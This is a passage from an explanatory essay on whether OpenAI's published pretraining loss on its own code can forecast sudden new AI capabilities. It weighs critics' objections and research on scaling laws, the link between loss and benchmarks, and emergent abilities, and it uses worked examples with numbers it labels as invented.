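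If the faster rate continued, a model at 0.76 would reach 0.70, the start of the range in which Pachocki expects new abilities, in less than five months. At the slower rate, it would take almost three years. The faster rate is based on less than a year of data, so this is a weak forecast, but it explains why he finds the matter urgent and why the slope of the curve matters more to his proposal than any single value.

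### Whether pretraining stalled

Raschka thought the chart confirmed what he had been saying since 2025, that pretraining had become boring but was not plateauing. Most of the attention had gone to reinforcement learning for reasoning and the software around the models, while developers kept improving pretraining through unglamorous work, such as deciding how much code to put in the training data.

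Mowshowitz instead concluded from the same points that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, at least at OpenAI.

Raschka and Mowshowitz can both be right. GPT-4.5 is evidence for Raschka, because it shows that OpenAI could still lower the loss in early 2025 by training a larger model. The other models of those years are evidence for Mowshowitz, because they became much better in use while their base models hardly improved at predicting code. The curve reflects which base models OpenAI chose to build on, a choice that involved cost as well as quality. A developer that wants a cheaper model, or would rather use its computing power for reinforcement learning, may keep the loss where it is for years without having reached a limit.

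A flat curve can even hide progress in pretraining. GPT-4o had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, but OpenAI sold it far more cheaply. A company that learns to reach the same loss with a smaller model has become better at pretraining, but a chart of loss against time doesn't show that improvement. So the chart supports the claim that OpenAI's products gained little from better prediction between 2023 and 2025, but not the stronger claim that research on pretraining stood still.

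Mowshowitz's reading is still awkward for Pachocki, because reasoning models were the most important change in AI during those years, and someone who followed only the loss would have missed their arrival. The reverse problem appears in 2026, when the loss shows a break in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's researchers found no such break in two indices of capability. They tentatively attribute the gap to differences in how well models use additional output tokens.

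### Anthropic's curve

Eight days after Pachocki's essay, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic, Google and other developers to publish their own scores or explain why they considered perplexity a poor metric. He did not mind if the numbers could not at first be compared between companies, because he thought the change in loss from one model to the next within a family mattered most.

Four days later, Anthropic published its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which also gives Kaplan's objections to using loss as a limit. Kaplan called Pachocki's article "a valuable contribution" and said that he was "responding in kind" with the curve. He set it beside OpenAI's, and the loss falls over time in both.

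Anthropic's curve also has a flat part. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, have almost the same loss, according to oaoage. GPT-4o and o1 date from the same months. Because the two companies tested on different code and both had models with nearly constant loss at the same time, the flat part of OpenAI's curve is less likely to be only a quirk of its test set. This is weak evidence, though, because the three Sonnet models may share a base model. If they do, they are as poor a guide to the progress of Anthropic's pretraining as o1 is to OpenAI's.

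Each company tests on its own code, so according to oaoage one can compare only the slopes of the two curves, not their heights. Suppose company A's code has an entropy floor of 0.3 and company B's has a floor of 0.5, perhaps because B's engineers choose less predictable names. If each company's model has an excess loss of 0.3, A will report a loss of 0.6 and B will report 0.8, although the models predict the code they are tested on equally well. If each company then reduces the excess by 0.1, the reported losses fall to 0.5 and 0.7. The different floors still keep the losses 0.2 apart, but both losses fall by the same amount.

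Even the comparison of slopes is approximate, because the same improvement in a model may not lower the loss equally on both codebases. If much of A's code consists of standard patterns that every recent model predicts almost perfectly, a better model can lower the loss on that code only slightly. B's curve could then fall faster than A's even if both companies were improving their models at the same rate. A sudden bend in one company's curve is easier to interpret, because the test text was the same before and after it.

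### Doubts about OpenAI's measurement

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI and existential risk, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out data is small.

A small sample would be a serious problem if chance could produce the fall of 2026. A rough calculation suggests that it could not. All the models predict the same text, so what matters is how much the difference between two models varies from token to token. If that difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the test has 100,000 tokens, the average difference has a standard error of

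0.5 / √100,000 ≈ 0.0016

(Both numbers are invented.) The gap of 0.002 between o1 and o3 could then easily be chance, while the fall from 0.90 to 0.76 is almost ninety times the standard error. The real uncertainty is larger, because tokens in the same file are not independent: a model that gets a function wrong will predict many of its tokens badly. Even if the 100,000 tokens carried only as much information as 1,000 independent ones, the standard error would be about 0.016, and the fall would still be nearly nine times as large.

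The sample's small size matters more for how representative the text is. A little of one company's code covers a limited number of programming languages and kinds of task. A model could improve on those and not on others, and repeating the test would not reveal this.

Ord objects more specifically to the use of code, arguing that recent models train with more focus on it, which confounds the comparison. A developer that doubles the share of code in its training data will probably get a model that predicts code better, even if the model predicts news articles and novels no better. Coding has become one of the main commercial uses of AI, so developers have had a strong reason to train on more code. Deciding how much code to include, Raschka's example of boring but useful work, is the kind of decision that would produce this result. The steep part of the curve would then partly reflect specialization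 in the material OpenAI tests on.

The best available answer comes from models whose parameters are public. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measures the perplexity of such models on code, web text and a mixture of other data, all more recent than the models' training data. The three sets of scores correlate strongly, and his main results hardly change whichever set he uses. He concludes that the focus on code "doesn't matter much".

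This makes Ord's objection less worrying but does not rule it out. Ivanov's models range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and larger models tend to predict everything better, so differences in size alone could produce much of the correlation. That would not show whether one company shifted its priorities between two dates, which is Ord's question. The correlations were also sometimes weaker for individual datasets than for the mixes, and OpenAI's test is an individual dataset. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the same thirteen models' losses on recent prose. If those losses fell as steeply in 2026, specialization in code could not be the main cause.

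Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. A tokenizer that divides the same text into fewer tokens raises the loss per token, so an uncorrected switch to one would hide some of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. The flat years would then look flatter than they were, which would exaggerate the contrast with 2026. The switch would not account for the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again after GPT-4o.

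### The missing figures for computing power

Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in pretraining) instead of date. Without that, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall in 2026 came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. A fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would look the same on the current chart whether OpenAI used a hundred times as much compute with its old method or kept compute the same and used a much better method.

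These two cases have different implications for the pace of AI. Larger training runs require chips, electricity and data centres, which take time to build and are hard to hide. A better method can lower the loss on machines that a company already has, and other companies can copy it once they learn of it. AI systems could also speed up this kind of progress by doing research, which is the feedback that Pachocki fears. He reportedly credits both research and compute for the acceleration, but the chart doesn't show how much each contributed. A chart of loss against compute would help separate them. If better methods caused most of the improvement, the loss of the 2026 models would fall well below the line that OpenAI's earlier models had followed.

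## How closely loss tracks performance on tests

Researchers were plotting loss against compute long before Raschka asked OpenAI for such a chart, and they call the curves they fit scaling laws. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, who later co-founded Anthropic and wrote its reply to Pachocki, showed with colleagues that a language model's loss falls predictably over many orders of magnitude of scale. According to Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, the most widely used formula is the one that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues popularized in 2022:

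L = E + A/P^α + B/D^β

Here P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to finished training runs. E is the entropy floor. The second term is the excess loss from too small a model, and the third is the excess from too little data. Compute is proportional to P times D, so if a developer increases both in the right proportion, the excess falls as a power of compute. With an exponent of 0.15 (an invented value), ten times the compute would cut an excess of 0.40 to 0.28, and a hundred times would cut it to 0.20.

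Kaplan's fits implied that model size should grow much faster than the amount of training data, but Hoffmann found that the two should grow at the same rate. Developers who followed Kaplan's advice trained their early models on too little text. Later researchers traced the disagreement to details of method that matter most in small models, such as which parameters to count.

Pachocki concedes that nobody knows the entropy floor, and estimates of E can't reliably supply it until the loss has begun to level off. When Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit on independent samples, each based on 128 runs of models with 4 to 34 million parameters, their estimates of E varied widely. OpenAI's loss was still falling fast in 2026.

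A scaling law predicts only the loss. Predicting a test score also requires a relation between loss and score, and the evidence for that relation is more mixed.

### Why a better predictor can get a lower mark

Many tests count how often a model's preferred answer is right, whereas the loss depends on how much probability the model gave to the right answer. Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions with two options each (the numbers are invented).

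| Model | Probability given to the right answer | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.80 on 90 questions, 0.40 on 10 | 90% | 0.29 |
| Confident | 0.99 on 93 questions, 0.01 on 7 | 93% | 0.33 |

The confident model answers more questions correctly but has the higher loss, because it gave each of its seven wrong answers a probability close to 1. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) gives the general rule that a more confident model has a better perplexity only if its accuracy has risen enough to match the added confidence.

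Loss and test performance usually improve together, but no theorem guarantees that the model with the lower loss will do better on a test. How closely the two track each other depends on which models one compares.

### Models trained on the same data

Loss tracks test performance most closely among models trained on the same data. Lourie and colleagues rely on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that such models have the same abilities whenever they have the same loss, even if they differ in size, architecture, tokenizer or training settings. They also checked this on two versions of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, which differ in where the network rescales its internal numbers. On several simple tests, including one of easy school science questions, accuracy followed the same trend with loss in both versions. The models were tiny, though, and the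 team chose tests on which tiny models can show some progress.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports the same pattern for models trained with different methods of stretching a limited supply of text. When the researchers plotted average accuracy on five tests against loss, runs of every method and size fell on a single curve. They also found a single curve for harder tests, including mathematics and programming problems, but for these they replaced accuracy with a measure of how well the model predicted a correct written solution. This result is less informative about ability because it relates one prediction score to another.

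Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, put such a curve into a formula. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three large text collections, and measured each model's average error on 17 tasks. The error followed

Err(L) = ε − k · exp(−γL)

where ε, k and γ are constants fitted to the results. Under this formula, equal steps down in loss bring growing reductions in error, and each reduction is larger than the one before by the same factor. That makes it easy to work out a prediction by hand. Suppose a developer has trained three small models and wants to know how a larger one, with an expected loss of 2.5, will do. The figures are invented.

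| Loss | Average error | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 70% | – |
| 3.5 | 66% | −4 points |
| 3.0 | 60% | −6 points |
| 2.5 (predicted) | 51% | −9 points |

The second reduction is 1.5 times the first, so the third should be 1.5 times the second, or 9 points. These numbers come from the constants ε = 0.78, k = 2.05 and γ = 0.81. A straight line through the last two measured models would have given 54 percent. The formula also fails at low losses, because with these constants it predicts a negative error once the loss drops below about 1.2.

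Gadre and colleagues predicted the results of their 6.9-billion-parameter models from experiments that used a twentieth of the compute. The table gives the relative error of their predictions. If a model's true error rate was 30 percent and the formula predicted 54 percent, the relative error would be 80 percent.

| Training data | ARC-Easy (school science) | LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | OpenBookQA (elementary science) | HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | Average of 17 tasks |
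|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.94% |

The predictions for the average are excellent, while those for single tasks range from good to useless. This is partly because chance puts a model above the trend on some tasks and below it on others. If scores on 17 tasks each varied independently by 10 points, their average would vary by only 10/√17, or about 2.4 points. But chance doesn't explain an error of 80 percent. An error that large is more typical of a task where small models hardly improve and larger ones suddenly do.

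The accuracy of the predicted averages also depends partly on which models are used in the fit. When the team left a model with 1.4 billion parameters out of the RedPajama fit, the relative error on the average rose from 0.05 to 10.64 percent. A developer therefore needs fairly large models to predict a large model's test results, but can predict its loss from models trained with much less compute.

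### Models from different developers

OpenAI and its rivals train on different data, so Pachocki's proposal works only if the relation holds across models with different training data. The best evidence that it does is *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, in which Yuzhen Huang and three colleagues tested 31 public base models from many developers on 12 benchmarks. The benchmarks covered knowledge and common sense, programming, and mathematics. For each area, the team collected about 100 million characters of matching recent text: web pages, GitHub code, and mathematical papers. They measured loss in bits per character because the models split text into tokens differently.

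Average benchmark scores rose almost in a straight line as loss fell. The correlation coefficient, which would be −1 if every model lay exactly on a falling line, was −0.93 overall and about −0.95 within each area. Correlations for single benchmarks were nearly as strong, at −0.951 for TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, and −0.881 for HellaSwag, where most models already scored above 80 percent and had little room to differ.

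This is compatible with the finding by Lourie and colleagues that changing the training data breaks the relation, because the two findings concern gaps of different sizes between models. The 31 models ranged from weak to strong, and loss ranks models well over such a range. But their average scores were still about 3 percentage points off the line, so two models with the same loss would typically differ by 3 or 4 points. That doesn't matter much when comparing a weak model with a strong one, but it can easily reverse the order of two close competitors.

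Three Qwen models missed the line in mathematics by much more, always scoring above it. They gave unusually high probabilities to even the least predictable tokens in two benchmarks, a sign that they had seen the material in training, so the team excluded them from the fit. This problem affects loss on fresh text less, because training a model on exam questions does not make it better at predicting papers published later.

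The correlation also depended on how well the text used to measure loss matched the test. It became much weaker when the team compared mathematics scores with loss on web pages, or knowledge scores with loss on code. Even a modest mismatch had an effect. Scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, correlated at −0.890 with loss on web pages and −0.930 with loss on textbooks. This is awkward for OpenAI because it publishes loss only on code, while Pachocki connects that loss with progress in mathematics. The mismatch may matter less for recent models, since Ivanov got much the same results from code as from web text.

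The size of the sample matters too. The correlation grew stronger as the team enlarged its sample of web text from 50,000 characters, then levelled off at about 3 million characters, or 750,000 to a million tokens at three or four characters per token. OpenAI has admitted that its held-out set is small, and this result gives a rough idea of how large a set should be for its loss to stand in for test results.

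### Code as the test text

Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, first repeated the earlier programming comparison with several newer models and found no clear correlation. They thought the tests were part of the cause. Base models often ignored the required format or left a placeholder instead of writing the program, and some had learned from instructions and answers during pretraining, which inflated their scores.

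To compare the models fairly, the team briefly trained each one on up to 4,995 examples of correctly formatted answers. The examples came from sources the models had probably already seen, so that they would teach format but little new knowledge. One small model, StarCoder2-3B, left 136 answers empty on one benchmark before this training and only one afterwards. The team then tested the models on writing, repairing, explaining and reasoning about programs in several languages, and measured their loss on 17 million characters of code from repositories newer than the models' training data.

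With these changes the correlation returned, at −0.956, but the relation was curved. The logarithm of the average score rose linearly as loss fell, so equal reductions in loss multiplied the score by equal factors. The typical error of this fit was 0.057, compared with 0.115 for a straight line through the scores themselves. Gadre's curve bends the same way. If the bend continued at OpenAI's level, the fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would have increased ability more per hundredth of loss than the fall from 0.99 to 0.91. On any fixed test the bend must eventually reverse, because no model can score above 100 percent.

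The experiment also shows how much the relation between loss and test performance depends on elicitation. The newer models' loss already reflected their abilities, but their test results matched it only after a little extra training brought them out. This supports Pachocki's view that a base model can have abilities that an ordinary test doesn't reveal.

Xuyang and colleagues repeated the comparison on private code from internal repositories, the kind of text OpenAI uses. The correlation was the same, but the typical error rose to 0.09. They attribute the larger error to the private set being less balanced than the public one and having weaker safeguards against leaked training data. The fit was looser still for single skills. Loss on SQL, a language for querying databases, predicted SQL scores poorly, probably because the models had trained mostly on Python. On a benchmark that covers many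 languages, OpenCoder's 1.5-billion-parameter model far outscored its 8-billion-parameter model, solely because of the smaller model's results in C and C++.

### Averages and single tasks

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data on how task performance changes with pretraining loss. They found that performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39 percent of cases. In the others, it could jump suddenly or get worse as the loss fell. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could also alter the trend completely, so a trend that one team finds for a task may not hold for another team that sets up the test slightly differently.

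Small models' test scores are also noisy. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared eight versions of a model with 150 million parameters, seven of which had trained on altered copies of the text as well as the original. All seven had higher average accuracy than the eighth, which scored 41.0 percent. But the order of the versions by loss did not exactly match their order by accuracy, and a difference of 0.05 in loss corresponded to only one or two percentage points of accuracy. That rate doesn't carry over to OpenAI's models, which are far larger and predict a different kind of text. But the comparison shows why a developer choosing between two similar methods often trusts the loss more than the test results.

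*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) examined how much text a model should process before each adjustment of its parameters. Across models with 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters, test results varied far more than loss between saved versions of the same model. But where the test results formed a clear curve, they indicated about the same best setting as loss did. In these experiments, loss seems to measure what the tests measure, with less noise.

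Developers can better predict a model's performance on individual tasks by measuring its loss on many sets of text instead of one. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports low errors in predicting each of 14 benchmarks this way, though an accurate fit required more than 200 separate sets of test text. A model's losses apparently contain a good deal of information about particular abilities, and averaging the losses into a single number removes most of it.

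### Equal loss, unequal ability

When developers change the mix of training data, loss can understate the gain in capability. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) studied models with a limited supply of text in a target language, and added text in a second language. Measured by loss on the target language, the addition was worth as much as having two to three times more text in that language. Measured by test accuracy, it was worth as much as having 2 to 13 times more, and the gap between the two measures widened as the models grew. For a safety limit, underestimating capability in this way is worse than overestimating it.

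Loss can also make a mix of training data look better than it is. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey of methods for choosing training data, warns that most of them rely on loss and choose poorly if the test text covers too few of a model's intended uses. As Ord's objection implies, OpenAI's test could have this problem because it covers only code.

Two models trained on the same data can reach the same loss and still differ in what they can do. Hong Liu and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They trained models on simplified data to the lowest possible loss, varying the models' size, the training algorithm or the length of training. The loss stayed the same, but performance on other tasks changed. The better models had reached flatter regions, where small shifts in the parameters hardly raised the loss. This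 plausibly helps in fine-tuning, which shifts the parameters.

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found something similar in ordinary language models by varying weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero during pretraining. Lower loss usually went with better results on later tasks. But in three of the five groups, some models with lower loss did worse than others with higher loss, and the weight decay that gave the lowest loss did not always give the best results.

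Longer pretraining can do comparable harm. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Jacob Springer and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After the same kind of fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version with more pretraining did over 2 percent worse on several standard benchmarks. This is a realistic case because developers often train small models, which are cheaper to run, for far longer than Hoffmann's formula recommends.

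The evidence on architecture is mixed. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compared very deep networks and found that, at one training setting, a new design called Keel had slightly higher loss than the usual design but did better on tests. This conflicts with Lourie and colleagues' finding that two related designs followed the same trend. Keel's result is weaker evidence because the gap in loss was small and was measured in training loss, which can differ from loss on held-out text. But Lourie's models were far smaller and would not have shown a difference that appears only in very deep networks.

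In long documents, the few tokens that depend on something a hundred pages earlier, like the murderer's name in the detective novel, hardly affect the average loss. *What Is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, presented in 2025 by Lizhe Fang and colleagues, found ordinary perplexity an unreliable guide to results on long-document tests. When they computed it only on tokens that a model predicted much better with the whole document in view, its correlation with those results strengthened to as much as −0.96. The linear relation in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* isn't evidence against this, because that study limited every model to 1,900 tokens of context.

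### What OpenAI's scores can predict

Pachocki concedes that perplexity has no direct link to real tasks. This is right about individual tasks, but it understates how well perplexity predicts average performance across many of them. Someone who knew only that one OpenAI base model had a loss of 0.91 and another had 0.76 could be confident that the second would do better across a broad set of tests. The losses of GPT-4o (0.904) and o3's base model (0.902) are too close to support such a prediction, since a change in the training data could easily outweigh the difference.

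These studies give the least support to links like the one Pachocki draws between a loss of 0.76 and breakthroughs in mathematics. He relates a single ability to loss on a different kind of text, across a series of models whose training data almost certainly changed. He may still be right about what happened at OpenAI, but another company's model with an equivalent loss and a different mix of training data might be better or worse at mathematics.

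Most of the models in these studies are also much less capable than the ones Pachocki is worried about. The largest model that Gadre's team trained had 6.9 billion parameters, and the comparisons by Huang's and Xuyang's teams stopped at about 70 billion. Ivanov included models with up to a trillion, but only ones whose parameters are public. The other studies mostly used short questions and small programming tasks, many of which current models answer almost perfectly. The published experiments cannot show whether the curves continue to the point where models prove long-standing conjectures. OpenAI could help by releasing its models' losses on mathematics and long documents, along with the test results of the same base models.

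## Why a smooth fall in loss can bring sudden abilities

Pachocki is less interested in average test scores than in abilities that earlier models lacked almost entirely. In his account, these abilities appeared one after another as the loss fell. The last column of the table lists other changes that could have contributed, which are not part of his account.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Ability Pachocki connects with it | What else had changed |
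|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | no comparable score | writing coherent paragraphs | a larger model, more text |
| GPT-3 (2020) | no comparable score | learning a task from examples in the prompt | a model over 100 times larger than GPT-2 |
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | about 0.99 | fluent conversation | training on people's ratings of answers |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 0.91 | useful chain-of-thought reasoning | from 2024, reinforcement learning for reasoning |
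| Models of 2026 | below 0.8 | expert-level cybersecurity, advanced mathematics | two years of that reinforcement learning |

GPT-3's ability was the strangest of these at the time. A user could type three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word, and the model would translate the fourth without any change to its parameters.

### The run of mathematical results

Mathematics is Pachocki's most detailed example. OpenAI had been testing its models on open problems for more than a year before the run of solutions that his colleagues watched on Slack. Cornelißen recounts that the run began as soon as the company switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76.

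OpenAI's publications from 2026 probably include some of those solutions. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) reports that an unreleased model disproved the conjecture during an evaluation. The company announced the disproof in May. *About FrontierMath*, by the research organization Epoch AI, counts the result as proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics.

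Ten more results followed on 1 August. The list reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* includes new limits on how densely equal balls can fill a high-dimensional space, and a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, which held that one can recover certain groups from algebras built out of them. Willison (2026) reports in *1st August 2026* that an internal version of Astra, then OpenAI's next major model, found the solutions for less than $2,000 a problem. On each problem, mathematicians had made no progress on the main result for at least a decade.

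On 6 October OpenAI published results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had put to an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions for 63 percent of the 372 and special cases for another 27 percent. One paper settled Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers, which asks whether any algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. Almost all the results came from a single AI agent working from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

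Matching these results to points on the loss chart takes some guesswork. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) infers from the chart's labels that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model with the same pretraining, produced one of OpenAI's major results. The August results also came from a version of Astra. The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture in the spring may have been an earlier one with a higher loss.

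Pachocki's two forecasts extend this history. He expects the next abilities, which he does not name, to appear between 0.68 and 0.70. He also thinks a run of pretraining advances is possible as soon as 2027, which would repeat in AI research what happened in mathematics. In his view, research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and on monitoring would hardly keep up.

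The analogy between mathematics and pretraining is imperfect. A computer can check a finished proof quickly, but researchers have to test an idea for better pretraining in experiments, and outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months. Small experiments can filter the ideas first, but a series of advances in pretraining would probably still take longer than a series of proofs. The fall in loss during 2026 adds little support for the analogy, since most of it reportedly came from long-running research and computing power. gw points to a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, which OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

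### Long chains of steps

Proving a theorem, writing a working program and breaking into a computer network all take many steps, and one mistake can ruin the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% | below 0.1% |
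| 0.95 | 60% | 8% | below 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 95% | 61% |

On a task of 50 steps, raising the accuracy per step from 0.90 to 0.91 adds less than half a percentage point to the success rate, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 24 points. A model whose accuracy per step improves steadily can therefore seem, to someone who sees only finished results, to learn nothing for a long time and then almost everything at once. Longer tasks also become possible later than short ones, which may partly explain why models could hold a conversation before they could write proofs.

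The same relation can be written with the loss. If ℓ is the average of −ln p over the steps that decide the outcome, then

success = exp(−nℓ)

The loss on the decisive steps, ℓ, is 0.105 at an accuracy of 0.90 and 0.010 at 0.99. That fall of less than 0.1 makes a model more than a hundred times as likely to get all 50 steps right. OpenAI's published loss is an average over all the tokens in its test, most of which are not decisive steps, so nobody can use it as ℓ in this formula.

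Models can also notice and repair their own mistakes. A model that gets 90 percent of its steps right and repairs nine in ten of its errors has an effective accuracy of 99 percent per step, which raises its success rate on 50-step tasks from 0.5 percent to 61 percent. Post-training can teach this kind of checking, so a model could cross the threshold without any change to its base model or loss.

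Repeated attempts make the threshold harder to locate. The model with an accuracy of 0.90 succeeds about once in 194 attempts, so in 200 attempts it has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once, slightly better than the stronger model's chance in a single attempt. This helps only where someone can easily recognize a success, as with a computer-checked proof. But OpenAI was working on problems of this kind, and a weak model given many attempts could be mistaken for a strong one.

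### All-or-nothing marking

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues popularized the idea that language models gain abilities abruptly. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so by this definition nobody can predict it simply by extrapolating the smaller models' performance. They also asked whether even larger models would gain more such abilities.

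In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the abruptness usually comes from how researchers mark the tests. Suppose three successive models get each digit of a five-digit answer right 50, 70 and 90 percent of the time. Their scores rise evenly if each digit is marked separately, but go from 3 to 17 to 59 percent if only fully correct answers count.

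Schaeffer and his colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models, which seemed to learn arithmetic suddenly. When the researchers counted how many tokens of each answer needed correcting, instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, the models improved smoothly with size. The researchers also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests on which many emergent abilities had been reported. Over 92 percent of these abilities appeared under two ways of marking, one that required an exact match and one that gave credit only if the model gave the right option the highest probability. The researchers also made image-recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough measure.

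They also pointed out that small tests hide weak abilities. A model that answers 0.5 percent of questions correctly has about a 60 percent chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test, and a zero would make it look unable to do the task at all.

A model's score on a multiple-choice test also depends on how it divides its probability among the wrong options. Suppose it gives the right answer a probability of 0.30. If it gives the other options 0.35, 0.20 and 0.15, it gets the question wrong. If it gives them 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, it gets the question right. The loss on the right answer is the same in both cases. This is one reason scores on single tests are harder to predict than loss.

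Schaeffer's objection matters for forecasting because a finer measure might reveal an ability while it is still too weak to be useful. It matters less to anyone who needs a correct result. A sum with four correct digits out of five is still wrong, and a proof with one false step is invalid, so useful results can arrive abruptly even if the underlying skill grows smoothly. A finer measure also requires a correct answer for comparison, which is available for arithmetic problems but not for open conjectures, because nobody has a correct proof of them yet.

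### Thresholds in the loss itself

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used loss, as Pachocki does, to look for sudden abilities. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. About every 43 billion tokens, they saved a copy of each model, tested it on 12 datasets, and plotted its scores against its loss.

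On eight of the datasets, which included tests of trivia, reading comprehension and common sense, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, then began to climb. These four were MMLU and C-Eval, which are collections of exam questions in English and Chinese respectively, and English and Chinese versions of the same set of mathematical word problems. Scores for all three models began to climb at about the same loss, regardless of model size. The team also trained 28 smaller models from scratch on at most 500 billion tokens each, and their scores stayed close to guessing on all four datasets.

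The format of the questions cannot explain the difference, because RACE, a reading test on which models improved from the start, uses multiple-choice exam questions much like MMLU's. Du and colleagues suspect that the four late datasets are harder, since a RACE question comes with the article that contains the answer, while an MMLU question can require university-level knowledge.

To answer Schaeffer, the team marked the two sets of exam questions again with finer measures. The first was the average probability that a model gave to the right option, and this too rose only after the loss had dropped below the threshold. The second was the Brier score,

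B = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − ŷᵢⱼ)²

where N is the number of questions, ŷᵢⱼ is the probability the model gave to option j of question i, and yᵢⱼ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower is better. The Brier score had already begun to improve before the threshold, which seems to support Schaeffer, but a model can improve it without learning any answers. On questions with four options, a model that puts all its probability on a random option has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives every option 0.25 has a score of 0.75. The second model knows no more about the subject than the first and is only less sure of itself.

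This is the best experimental support for Pachocki's view that a falling loss can bring abilities that earlier results did not show. Du and colleagues redefine an emergent ability as one that appears in models with a lower loss but not in those with a higher loss. But their models' scores rose gradually after the loss reached the threshold of 2.2, and the models were still poor at exams at that point. If mathematics followed the same pattern, a model that solves famous open problems would have a loss well below the level at which its mathematical ability began to grow.

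The experiment also doesn't show where any threshold lies on OpenAI's scale, because the figure of 2.2 depends on the text and tokenizer that the team used. The team could see where each curve turned because it had saved copies at short intervals, while OpenAI has published thirteen points for four years of models. The model that solved the problems had a loss of 0.76, but the record would look the same if the ability had become strong enough at 0.80 and OpenAI had no model at that level to try on the same problems.

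The quantization theory of Michaud and colleagues, in which models learn skills in separate chunks, suggests how abrupt learning could produce a smooth loss curve. Suppose a skill matters for one token in a thousand and lowers the loss on those tokens by 1. Learning it lowers the average loss by 0.001, so 80 such skills could account for the difference of 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A model could learn each skill within a short stretch of training, but with so many learned at different times, the average loss would appear to fall steadily.

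### The same fall closer to the floor

A fall in loss of a given size may also matter more near the entropy floor, because it removes a larger share of the remaining excess above the floor. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The same fall would take a model from 0.76 to 0.68, the bottom of the range where Pachocki expects new abilities. If the floor were 0.60, the first fall would have removed about a fifth of the excess (0.08 of 0.39), while the second would remove half (0.08 of 0.16).

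| Assumed floor | Share of the excess removed from 0.99 to 0.91 | Share of the excess removed from 0.76 to 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 12% | 17% |
| 0.50 | 16% | 31% |
| 0.60 | 21% | 50% |
| 0.65 | 24% | 73% |

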